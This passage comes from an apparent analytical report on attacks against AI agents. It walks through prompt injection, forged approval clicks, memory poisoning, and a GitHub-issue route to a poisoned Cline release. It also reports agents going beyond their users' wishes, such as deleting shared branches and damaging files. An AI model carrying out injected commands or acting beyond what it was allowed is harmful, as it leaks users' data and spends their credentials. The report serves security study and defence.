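In both ClaudeBleed and the OpenClaw case, the attacker's script ran in a browser on the same computer as the agent. Claude Dispatch, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, removed that limit by letting people message Claude from a phone and have it work on their desktop computer. According to NDTV's *This New Claude Feature Lets Your Phone Run Your PC. Here's How*, the Anthropic engineer who announced it said that Claude would run code in a sandbox, an area separated from the rest of the computer, and would need the user's approval before taking any action.

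In *ThisBash Escape*, a report that Forever Security published on 4 November 2026, Weizman found that an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai could reach Dispatch, as well as the phone. Any browser extension able to control that website could therefore send instructions to Claude Desktop, the program that works with local files and runs commands, and they would appear to come from the user.

In the demonstration, Weizman submitted four prewritten prompts and automated the clicks on the website's approval buttons. Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar software package but did so after further messages. The package then opened the computer's calculator, a common harmless way to prove that an attacker can run code. Claude Desktop ran the commands with its own access to the computer. The attack used no flaw in the browser itself, and the extension stayed within its browser permissions.

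The approval step that Anthropic's engineer had described did exist, but its buttons were on a page that the extension controlled, so the extension could approve the installation while the user was away from her computer. The ClaudeBleed patch at least put its approval step in a panel that page scripts could not reach.

Dispatch connects devices through the user's Claude account, so the browser and the desktop can be on different computers. Weizman gives the example of an employee who signs in to her personal Claude account on a work laptop. A malicious extension in her browser at home can then run code on the laptop, which may hold source code and passwords for the company's cloud services. The company could be exposed even if it had banned every extension on its own machines.

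Anthropic's help page for Dispatch, *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, warns that instructions from a phone can trigger real actions on a computer and advises users to make sure they trust every app and service in the chain. The advice is sound, but the page describes the chain as a phone, a desktop and the services connected to them, so a user who followed it would have had little reason to think about the extensions in her desktop browser.

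### Anthropic's response

Weizman reported the flaw on 14 May 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that the report was valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. The flaw was still exploitable when Weizman published the findings 174 days after reporting them.

Anthropic had begun to withdraw Dispatch by then but had not finished. In August the help page still offered it to subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. By 7 November Anthropic had changed the page to list Dispatch as in limited beta on some plans and closed to new users, though existing users could "keep using it for now". The page gave no end date and did not mention the flaw. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) had no entry on the withdrawal as of 12 November.

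Retiring Dispatch may not solve the whole problem. Weizman writes that the same attack is also possible through Remote Control for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and through sessions in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Both features are designed to let a web session direct an agent on the user's computer. The ThisBash report leaves the wider discussion to a later article, so there is less evidence for these features than for Dispatch.

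### Related attacks on browser agents

The same kind of trust appears in three other disclosures, which affected products from several companies. One of them, ShadowPrompt, again involved Claude's Chrome extension. TechRadar's *No clicks, no permission prompts. Just visit a page* reports that Koi Security found the extension treated every subdomain of claude.ai as safe. One subdomain had a cross-site scripting flaw, which let an outsider make the site run their code in a visitor's browser. The victim only had to visit a malicious page, without installing anything.

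Atlas, OpenAI's browser, had a similar weakness. Hacktron, which makes a tool for finding software flaws, discovered that Atlas gave every page on chatgpt.com, openai.com and their subdomains access to powerful browser controls. Chrome normally gives that kind of access only to its own internal pages. Hacktron searched for several days and found a scripting flaw on OpenAI's discussion forum. The flaw affected only logged-in visitors, so the researchers used another weakness to log the victim in automatically.

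Hacktron could then open and close tabs and see the address of every page in the browser as it loaded. In an OAuth login, the address of the page the browser returns to may contain a one-time code. Hacktron captured such a code from GitHub and used it to reach the victim's repositories. The attack took over controls built for the Atlas agent, but the researchers failed when they tried to start the agent itself and make it send out the victim's emails.

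The third disclosure, BragJack, came from Weizman in September 2026 and covered five products. The malicious extension needed two common permissions, to change web pages and to change network traffic. It used them to insert code into the page that the assistant trusted.

| Case | What the product trusted | What an attacker needed | What it opened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowPrompt | Pages on claude.ai and its subdomains | A scripting flaw on one subdomain and a visit to a malicious page | Theft of sensitive data through Claude's extension | Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.41 |
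| Atlas | Pages on chatgpt.com, openai.com and their subdomains | A scripting flaw on OpenAI's forum and a visit to a malicious page | Tab controls, page addresses and login codes | OpenAI fixed it on 23 October 2025, the day of the report |
| BragJack | The web page through which each maker directs its assistant | A malicious extension with two permissions | Local files in Chrome and Comet; the agent in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome | Google and Microsoft released fixes; the other three findings have no CVE number |

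BragJack varied by product. In Chrome, the extension could use the Gemini assistant's access to read local files, take screenshots and turn on the camera and microphone, but it could not direct an agent. Google fixed this flaw, which CISA rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, in early January 2026.

Comet was the worst case, according to Weizman. Xakep's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) explains that Comet's agent trusted several Perplexity addresses, including a test site with weaker protection than the main one. The test site normally redirected visitors to the main site, but the extension blocked the redirect and inserted its own script. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* reports that the agent then read the last five emails in the researchers' test account and sent a summary of them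 to another address.

Microsoft's Edge was harder to attack because it separates a mode in which the assistant thinks from one in which it acts, and Weizman had to submit a prompt at the moment the assistant switched between them. The Hacker News reports that the flaw has a severity of 4.2 and that Microsoft fixed it on 2 July. The bounties ranged from $600 for Claude in Chrome and $900 for Opera Neon to $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet.

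### How far to trust the findings

Most of these researchers work for companies that sell security products, and some of the reports also serve as advertising. The researchers therefore have a reason to describe the consequences in the strongest terms, as with Luz's comparison to the compromise of a whole workstation. All of these cases were demonstrations, and The Hacker News says that nobody has seen BragJack used in a real attack.

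The makers' responses support many of the central claims. OpenClaw's developers and OpenAI each released a fix within a day, and OpenAI also paid Hacktron $5,000. Google and Microsoft fixed the BragJack flaws in their products. Anthropic told LayerX that it already knew of the ClaudeBleed flaw, and according to Weizman it accepted the ThisBash report as valid. The bypass of the ClaudeBleed patch, however, rests only on LayerX's account, and the BragJack findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome rest only on Forever Security's.

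### Where a message comes from and who sent it

In each of these cases, the system correctly verified a message's origin but wrongly treated that as proof that the user had sent the command. OpenClaw's gateway verified that the connection came from the user's computer, Claude in Chrome that the message came from a claude.ai page, and Dispatch that the session belonged to the user's account. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to be skeptical of shortcuts that reuse an old check applies here. A login shows that the user was present at some earlier time, and an agent that accepts every later command from the session relies on that one check for all of them.

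Web developers have dealt with a version of this problem for years. Many sites block the cross-site requests that Barth warned about by adding a secret value to their pages and rejecting requests that lack it. Other websites can't read the value, but an extension with access to the page can, so this defence may not stop a hostile extension.

Weizman calls the technique in BragJack and ThisBash "prompt forcing" to distinguish it from ordinary prompt injection, because the attacker's words reach the model as the user's own request. Training a model to ignore commands in emails therefore doesn't help. The model can still object to the request itself, as Claude did when it hesitated over the unfamiliar package. But programmers also install unfamiliar packages for good reasons, so a model that always refused would be much less useful to them.

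A shorter list of trusted addresses would have prevented some of these attacks. If Claude's extension had trusted only the main claude.ai site, the flawed subdomain in ShadowPrompt would have been useless to an attacker. OpenAI's forum and Perplexity's test site would also have been useless if they had been left off the trusted lists. A shorter list would not have prevented ClaudeBleed or ThisBash, where the attacker's script ran on the main site.

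For those cases, the agent would need evidence that a script on the page cannot produce. One possibility is to ask for confirmation on the computer that will carry out the command, in a window that web pages cannot control. Another is to verify the device that sends the command. In June 2026 Anthropic added a setting called Trusted Devices, which lets administrators require members to verify a device before using it to remotely control Claude Code on their computer. This could stop commands from an unverified home computer, but commands from a browser extension on a verified computer might still get through if Anthropic checks only the device and not what is running on it. The setting is available only on Team and Enterprise plans, so an employer could not use it to protect a work laptop on which someone has signed in to a personal account.

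## How content the agent reads becomes a command

ClaudeBleed and the other browser attacks needed a script on a trusted page or on the user's own computer. An outsider can also command an agent by writing something that it will read. When the employee connected her assistant to her inbox, she used the consent screen to give it permission only to read her mail. But this also let anyone who knows her address, such as the supplier who sent the invoice, send the assistant commands.

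The same applies to a calendar, where the outsider only has to send an invitation, and to a public issue tracker, where anyone with an account can file a bug report. "Read-only" access limits what the agent can do to the mailbox, but a message there can still cause the agent to act elsewhere, with permissions the user granted for other tasks. An ordinary mail program also shows the user text from strangers, but it doesn't carry out their requests.

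### A calendar invitation in Comet

On 3 March 2026 Zenity (2026), which sells security software for AI agents, disclosed a family of attacks called PleaseFix. Two of them targeted Perplexity's Comet browser through a calendar invitation with normal meeting details at the top and the attacker's instructions far below, where the recipient was unlikely to scroll. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, its agent read the whole description and carried out the attacker's steps as if they were part of accepting it. Zenity describes the attacks as "zero-click", although they required that request from the user. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* calls this "intent collision", because the agent merges the user's request and the outsider's text into a single plan.

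The first attack targeted files on the user's computer. Browsers can open local files when someone enters a file address, which is normally harmless because only the user can do it. Comet's agent had the same ability. In the demonstration, it searched the folders, opened a file of dummy credentials, and sent the contents to the attacker's server by putting them in the address of a page it loaded. This required no further permission because browsers load pages routinely. In one version Comet displayed a warning, but Zenity notes that the data had already left the machine.

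Perplexity rated the flaw critical. On 23 January 2026, three months after Zenity's report, Perplexity blocked the agent from opening file addresses. The block is in the browser's code, so text in an invitation cannot make the model lift it, and users can still open their own files. Such a block has to cover every address that leads to the same file, and within four days Zenity had found a form of address that it missed. Perplexity released a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked. Zenity's later overview, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, describes another bypass, which Zenity also reported, but does not state whether Perplexity has fixed it.

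The second attack used the browser extension of 1Password, a password manager that Perplexity had integrated with Comet. In the configuration Zenity Labs tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the browser in to 1Password's website. This standing privilege spared the user from retyping her password, but 1Password had no way to distinguish her actions from the agent's. The agent opened her vault, revealed a stored password and sent it out through a web address as before. In a longer version, it changed the account password and collected the Secret Key, a code that 1Password requires on new devices. Zenity notes that multi-factor authentication would have kept the attacker from logging in to the stolen account, but would not have stopped the agent from reading passwords in the open vault.

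Perplexity's response to this attack was weaker. It improved the detection of injected instructions, made the agent ask for confirmation more often, and added a setting that bars the agent from chosen websites. Only that setting is a firm block, and it covers only the sites someone has listed. 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, but it added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask before filling in a password. Users had to enable both options themselves when Zenity published its findings. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* reports that Perplexity fixed the underlying problem before the disclosure, which overstates the fix for the password attack.

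Zenity demonstrated these attacks on its own test accounts. The researchers rewrote the invitation until it worked reliably with many different user requests. A real attacker could do the same and then send the victim a single invitation. The problem also extends beyond Comet. Zenity presented attacks on AI browsers from five companies at the Black Hat conference in August, according to the OECD incident record *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026).

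### From a GitHub issue to a software release

Cline is an open-source programming assistant that its maker says has passed five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an AI agent to sort the issues in Cline's GitHub repository. The agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and started whenever anyone opened an issue. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the resulting weakness, explains in *Clinejection* (2026) how an attacker could use the text of an issue to gain control over Cline's releases.

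The developers had inserted each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt and given the agent a command line. An attacker could therefore use a title to instruct Claude to install a software package that would run the attacker's code. Khan tried this in a copy of the repository, and Claude complied in every attempt. The agent's GitHub permissions allowed it to read the code and edit issues, but not to change the code or publish anything.

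The attacker then went through a build cache shared by the sorting job and the nightly release job. GitHub runs a project's automated jobs on temporary machines, and the cache stores software components so that each job doesn't have to download them again. Code running in the sorting job could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine entries, then leave altered ones in their place. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the release job would load the altered entries and run the attacker's code. That job held tokens for publishing test versions of Cline, and the same tokens also worked for the main releases.

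A different trust decision failed at each step. The agent treated a stranger's issue title as an instruction from Cline, and the release job trusted the cache because it belonged to the same project. The package registries would accept the tokens from anyone who held them. Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) concludes that giving a model a command line while it reads untrusted input amounts to giving every GitHub user a command line.

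Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, followed up several times without a substantive answer, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version. The management page then showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan they had valid credentials. Khan passed the message on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had replaced them all.

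At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0. Its only addition was a script that installed OpenClaw, the agent from Luz's attack. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., 7 hours and 57 minutes later, which supports the usual figure of eight hours. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity for the figure of roughly 4,000 downloads. Rizwan gives no count to compare it with. The number of affected machines may be lower, because one automated build server can download the same package many times.

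Endor Labs, another security company, told The Hacker News that it considered the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its gateway. But the intruder could have used the same token to publish a harmful version.

No public evidence shows conclusively how the intruder got the token. Khan found suspicious failures in the release job between 31 January and 3 February that fit a tampered cache. The route through the sorting agent was open, and he considers it the most obvious way in, but he could not confirm that the intruder used it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* likewise says only that the intruder "reportedly" used the agent.

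Cline has since stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. It also no longer keeps a long-lived npm token, and the release job now proves its identity to npm each time it publishes. This second change would have prevented the release on 17 February, when the intruder used a token that should have stopped working eight days earlier. It would not stop an attacker's code already running inside the release job, so the change to the cache matters too.

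### When the instruction enters memory

Many assistants keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat their preferences. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the invoice assistant, in which an email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but one that saves the claim as a preference might forward every later invoice as well.

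They describe memory with two operations. After session t, the system updates its memory:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

Here τ_t is the record of the session, including everything the agent read, and U is whatever procedure turns that record into notes. Before the session, the system had retrieved the notes that seemed relevant to the user's request x_t:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

The runtime puts the retrieved notes c_t in front of the user's request. The update U can drop the source of a claim. If it shortens "an email from a supplier says the user wants invoices forwarded" to "the user wants invoices forwarded", the note looks like any other user preference in the next session. Deleting the email or revoking a stolen token doesn't remove the note, so it keeps working after the attacker has gone, as a scheduled task added by the attacker would.

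To measure this, Yang and colleagues ran an agent through sequences of ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with a new session for each task. They added the attacker's text only once, to one tool result in the first session. The main test used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, five open-source memory systems and 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks. They also tried versions of the text that another model had refined by trial and error for each memory system.

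| Memory system | Stored at least part of the text | Retrieved it in later sessions | Later tasks affected | Runs with a later success | Same, with refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

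With the unrefined text, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in the first session in only 21% to 25% of runs, but four of the five systems stored at least part of the text almost every time. An agent can therefore ignore an instruction when it first reads it and still follow it later. With A-MEM, Graphiti and Memora, more runs had a successful attack in at least one later session than in the first.

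The text also spread, because when an agent acted on a poisoned note, the system could save a new note about what the agent had done. Depending on the memory system, between 18% and 40% of the sessions that retrieved the unrefined text retrieved these later copies, with or without the original. Someone cleaning up after an attack would have to find the copies too.

These memories were empty at the start, which helped the attacker. Yang and colleagues also ran longer, mixed sequences after filling each memory with about 50 harmless conversations, and the share of later tasks affected fell to between 0% and 5.3%. The attack had no later successes with Letta, but it had at least one in 45% of runs with Memora.

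Models also differ in how readily they save a false memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents such as news articles, code and legal filings. GPT-5.5 stored a false memory in up to 99.8% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 15 of the 200 memories that were meant to influence an agent's later actions.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that poisoned memories shifted between 55% and 67% of responses towards the attacker's goal. Memories from tools or other agents did more harm than those from the user's own input. Attackers can also use browser history. Zenity found that a single click could plant false entries there, which AI browsers later treated as facts about the user. The entries stayed until the user cleared her history.

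Recording the source of each note would at least let the system treat a supplier's claim differently from the user's instruction, provided that the label survives every summary and copy. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. They also found that agents that save and retrieve notes more freely are better at long tasks but easier to poison, so developers who restrict memory lose some of its benefit.

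### How often an injection succeeds

The first-session results for GPT-5.6-Luna with the unrefined text are also a current measurement of ordinary prompt injection. The memories were still empty then, so the five systems' figures, which average 23%, are nearly repeats of the same test.

That average applies to one model, one set of tasks and one style of attack. Khan's issue title worked on Claude Opus 4.5 every time, but he wrote it for a particular agent with command-line access and does not report how many attempts he made. Refinement doesn't always raise an attack's immediate success rate. The refined texts in MemoryDojo, which the optimiser selected for their effect on later sessions, succeeded in the first session in 4% to 26% of runs.

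Suppose a much better defended assistant follows only 1% of the hostile messages it reads, and that one such message arrives on each of 250 working days. If p is the chance of success per message and n the number of messages, the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The assistant would therefore have a 92% chance of obeying an attacker at least once in a year, even though it refuses 99 messages out of 100.

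The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Real attempts often aren't. If an attacker sends the same message every day and the model has learned to resist that wording, 250 copies may have little more chance of succeeding than one, in which case 92% is too high. But if an attacker can see which messages fail and change them, or can rehearse on a private copy of the agent as Zenity did, the chance per message may rise well above 1%.

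## Why approval prompts fail to establish consent

An obvious remedy for an assistant that obeys one hostile message in a hundred is an approval gate, which makes the assistant ask for confirmation before it acts. If a supplier's invoice leads it to try to forward an employee's whole mailbox to a stranger, the employee gets the request and refuses.

An approval prompt works only if a click on "Allow" is good evidence that the employee, not another program, made the click. The approval also has to cover the specific action and its arguments, such as sending these particular messages to this address, rather than a general wish to have her email dealt with. And it has to be current, because the permission she gave when she connected the mailbox last month covered what she had in mind then. Several products have failed one or more of these conditions. Even an approval that meets them all is weak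 evidence of consent if she clicked without reading.

### Clicks that no person made

In ThisBash, the attacker's extension could press the approval buttons itself. In July 2026, Manifold Security disclosed a related weakness it had found in Claude in Chrome.

After ClaudeBleed, Anthropic stopped web pages from passing arbitrary text to Claude through the extension. A page could now start only nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments (The Hacker News, 2026). Clicking a certain button on claude.ai started a task. Browsers label every click to show whether it came from the user or a script, but Claude in Chrome did not check the label. Any other extension that could run a script on claude.ai could therefore create the button and click it to start a task.

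In the default mode, "Ask before acting", Claude displayed an approval box and read nothing until the user clicked it. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran without any prompt. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the first mode and 9.6 in the second.

The approval box was an obstacle, but it didn't show the user who had started the task. Malwarebytes notes that the user might see only a normal-looking Claude interaction or a brief permission prompt. Someone who often asks Claude about her email could easily approve the request.

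Manifold also found that a setting in the address of Claude's side panel could turn off all permission checks. A red banner warned the user, but only after the session had started. In the version Manifold examined, only Claude in Chrome could create an address with this setting, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to use it.

Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both reports. It said it was already tracking the cause of the forged clicks under the ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". On the second problem, it argued that the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already chosen to run unattended. Anthropic marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June, but Manifold found the same code in version 1.0.80 on 7 July. The Hacker News unpacked that version and confirmed both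 findings. As of 14 July, Anthropic had not released a patch or responded publicly.

Manifold suggests blocking the forged clicks with one line of code that rejects any click made by a script. That would stop this attack, but even a genuine click may not show consent, because the user may not know what it will trigger.

### AgentForger

OpenAI's Workspace Agents feature lets employees build an agent by describing it in a chat. The employee normally decides what the agent should do, which services it can use, which actions need her approval and when to publish it. Zenity Labs found that an attacker could make all of these choices for her with one link. It calls this attack AgentForger.

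The link led to the real ChatGPT website and contained an instruction in its URL. When a logged-in user opened the link, the agent builder submitted the instruction as if she had typed it. The attack worked only if she had access to Workspace Agents and had already connected at least one service, such as Outlook or Slack.

The builder then created an agent and attached the services the victim had connected earlier. No new consent screen appeared, because she had already approved those connections for her own use of ChatGPT. By default, the agent would have had to ask her before sending an email or making other changes. The instruction was to change this setting to "Never ask", and in Zenity's test the builder did so for Outlook. It also published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes. Finally, it started the preview, which is meant for testing an agent before publishing it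 but ran this one on her real accounts.

After that, the agent would continue even if the victim closed the page. At each run, it looked in her inbox for emails from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them, and emailed back the results. In Zenity Labs' demonstrations, the agent mapped a company's staff and projects, found passwords in Slack, and sent colleagues a link to a fake login page from the victim's Teams account.

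Zenity gives two root causes. The builder ran an instruction from a link without confirming that the user wanted to submit it, and the same instruction could change security settings, including the approval policy. The first is a form of cross-site request forgery, the misuse of a logged-in browser that Barth warned about. In the classic attack, the forged request does one thing, such as changing the email address on an account, whereas AgentForger's created a program that could keep making its own requests.

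If the builder had only filled in the text box and waited for the user to press a button, the user would have had a chance to read the instruction. If the builder had been unable to change the approval setting, the attacker could still have created the agent, but the agent's first attempt to email the results would have triggered a prompt.

The victim's only action during the attack was to open a link. OpenAI's system treated that click, together with her earlier permission to connect Outlook, as consent to a new agent, its schedule and every email it would send. Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on 8 June. Zenity does not describe the fix, so it is unclear whether an instruction in the builder can still turn approvals off.

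### Approving more than the user meant

An approval can also cover too much when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's log of agent mistakes in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project) and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

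It is hard to tell how far a person's consent extends. Anthropic built a classifier model to review proposed actions in place of the user and tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having already agreed, for example because she had approved a similar action earlier. In ClaudeBleed, LayerX likewise found that a repeated general "yes" could satisfy a request for a more specific confirmation.

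A prompt that shows the exact command may not help much if the user can't predict what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt was uninformative. For example, one agent asked permission to run a Python set-up script. The request looked routine, but the script could contain any code.

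Users may also be too confident in their own checks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes subtly wrong. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the subtle defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence that something was wrong. They could at least test finished work, whereas a person who approves an action in advance has only a description of it.

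### Modes that remove the question

Many products let one approval apply indefinitely, through options such as "Act without asking", "Never ask", and the "don't ask again" button in Claude Code. These options make long tasks practical, but the user is approving actions before anyone knows what they will be, including any that the agent might later take because of a hostile email.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a general-purpose tool such as Python, which can run almost anything, so a rule that looks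 narrow may in practice remove the approval requirement.

Experienced users skip approvals more often. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, summarising earlier research by Anthropic, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, and that the figure was over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic attributes this to growing trust. That trust may be well founded for ordinary work, but users can learn little from months of such work about how the agent will behave when it first reads a hostile message.

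In the study of damaged files, automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports. The study collected only cases where something went wrong, so this figure does not measure how risky automatic approval is. The study does suggest why people use it, since they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts in one session.

### Approval fatigue

In a post for NIST, which @IT dates to 27 August 2026, Fisher warns that agents that ask for approval too often teach people to click "allow" by reflex. Fisher compares this to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker sends login requests to a victim's phone until she approves one to stop them. With agents, ordinary work can cause the same fatigue before an attacker does anything. If an employee approves a transfer by reflex, the record will still show her approval, so she may be held responsible for a decision she never really made.

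Fisher also warns about agents that ask for information partway through a task. Such questions are useful when the agent needs to know which of two invoices to pay, but an agent could also ask for a password and use it to act as the user. The Model Context Protocol has a feature for asking users questions, and advises against using it to request sensitive information.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier count. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

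An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

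The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and developers protecting their own code might be more careful. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more alert than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support a product decision. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans use the automated check by default instead of asking the user each time, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. Still, 13.6% is so low that even a much more careful group could miss most dangerous commands.

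For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Their findings suggest that how closely people check an agent depends on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. They conclude that a permission system should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may just be tired. A "don't ask again" button does the opposite by offering to make the choice permanent when the user is most likely to want the prompts to stop.

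### What approval gates can stop

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some users who reject a plan probably want the work done differently and have not spotted any danger. Even so, people seem to read a plan more critically than a single command, perhaps because a plan describes the work in terms they can judge.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured refusals more directly. 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and another relied on a model to review them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing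 information, deleting things and reading private information.

The group that set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that decided every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

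These figures also give a rough estimate of how many overreaching actions a gate can stop. At four rules per person, 140 rules means 35 people, who faced 35 × 7 = 245 overreaching actions in total. If 148 went ahead, the group blocked 97, or about 40%. Adding the 20-point difference gives about 60% for the people who decided each action separately. With no checks, the scripted agent would presumably have carried out all the overreaching actions.

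That is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and they saw at most 18 prompts in a simulated day of email, purchases and other everyday tasks. Anthropic's testers were trying to write software, and some had clicked through more than 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared.

Reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself. Yan's rules cut the average from 18.0 to 10.9, and the group that used them blocked less. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

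To see what these rates would mean over a year, take again the assistant that follows 1% of hostile messages and reads one on each of 250 working days. If the employee refuses a share c of the resulting actions, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.01(1 − c))²⁵⁰

Without a gate, c is 0 and P is 92%. If c is 13.6%, the rate from Anthropic's experiment, P is still 89%. If c is 60%, P falls to 63%. To bring P below 10%, the employee would have to refuse about 96% of the harmful actions. These figures are only illustrations, because the two measured rates come from other tasks and the formula again treats the attempts as independent. But they suggest that a gate can't be the main protection for an agent that reads hostile text every day if people often approve harmful actions by mistake.

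Requiring approval is more promising for a few serious actions. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems even when its automated check is on. Fisher suggests reducing the number of prompts by having the user approve a "flight plan", a set of actions agreed in advance. The user can't foresee a hostile email that arrives after she approves the plan, so something would still have to stop the agent from departing from it.

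For the invoice assistant, the company could require approval only when a payment goes to a new bank account. The employee might then see one prompt a month, showing the payee, the account number and the amount. The prompt could appear in the bank's app on her phone, where neither the assistant nor an extension in her desktop browser could press the button. The bank would have to tie her approval to those details, so that any change to the account or the amount required a new approval. A convincing invoice could still fool her. Neither Yan nor Anthropic tested this kind of approval step.

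## How permissions get lost between user, agent and sub-agent

A prompt in the bank's app protects the company only if the payment service requires one. Suppose instead that the service accepts any payment the company's finance agent submits. The employee has given her assistant permission only to read her mail. A fraudster posing as a supplier emails her, claiming that a bill for $8,400 is overdue and asking for payment to a new account.

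### The invoice, one handover at a time

The assistant's runtime fetches the message for the seven o'clock summary, and the model treats the request in it as part of its task. The assistant can't pay anyone, so it sends the finance agent a job with the amount and the account number. The finance agent takes jobs from several programs in the company and holds the company's credential for the payment service. Its model might flag the job as questionable. If it complies instead, the finance agent's runtime attaches the credential and the payment service sends the money.

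Every credential in this sequence is genuine, and none gains a permission. The read-only limit applied to the assistant's mail token, which the finance agent never used. The payment service receives none of the four facts that could have justified refusing the payment.

| Fact | Where the system still has it | Where it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The account number came from an outsider's email | The mailbox, and the runtime that fetches the message | The model copies the number into the job without its source |
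| The employee asked only for a summary | The assistant's prompt | The assistant describes the job to the finance agent as a payment |
| The assistant may only read mail | The mail service and the mail token | The finance agent receives a job without a token, and so without the limit |
| The job came from the assistant, which was working for the employee | The finance agent's runtime | The runtime calls the payment service with the company's credential alone |

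The payment service receives only a payee, an amount and a valid credential. It can trace the request back only as far as the finance agent, which is not enough for complete mediation.

Permissions can also pass too far down a chain of agents. An O'Reilly article on delegation describes an analyst's assistant that has access to a customer database and asks a second agent to summarise recent transactions. The second agent now works with customer records although no policy gave it access, which the article calls a "ghost permission". Its author is developing a protocol to fix such problems and so has a stake in the diagnosis.

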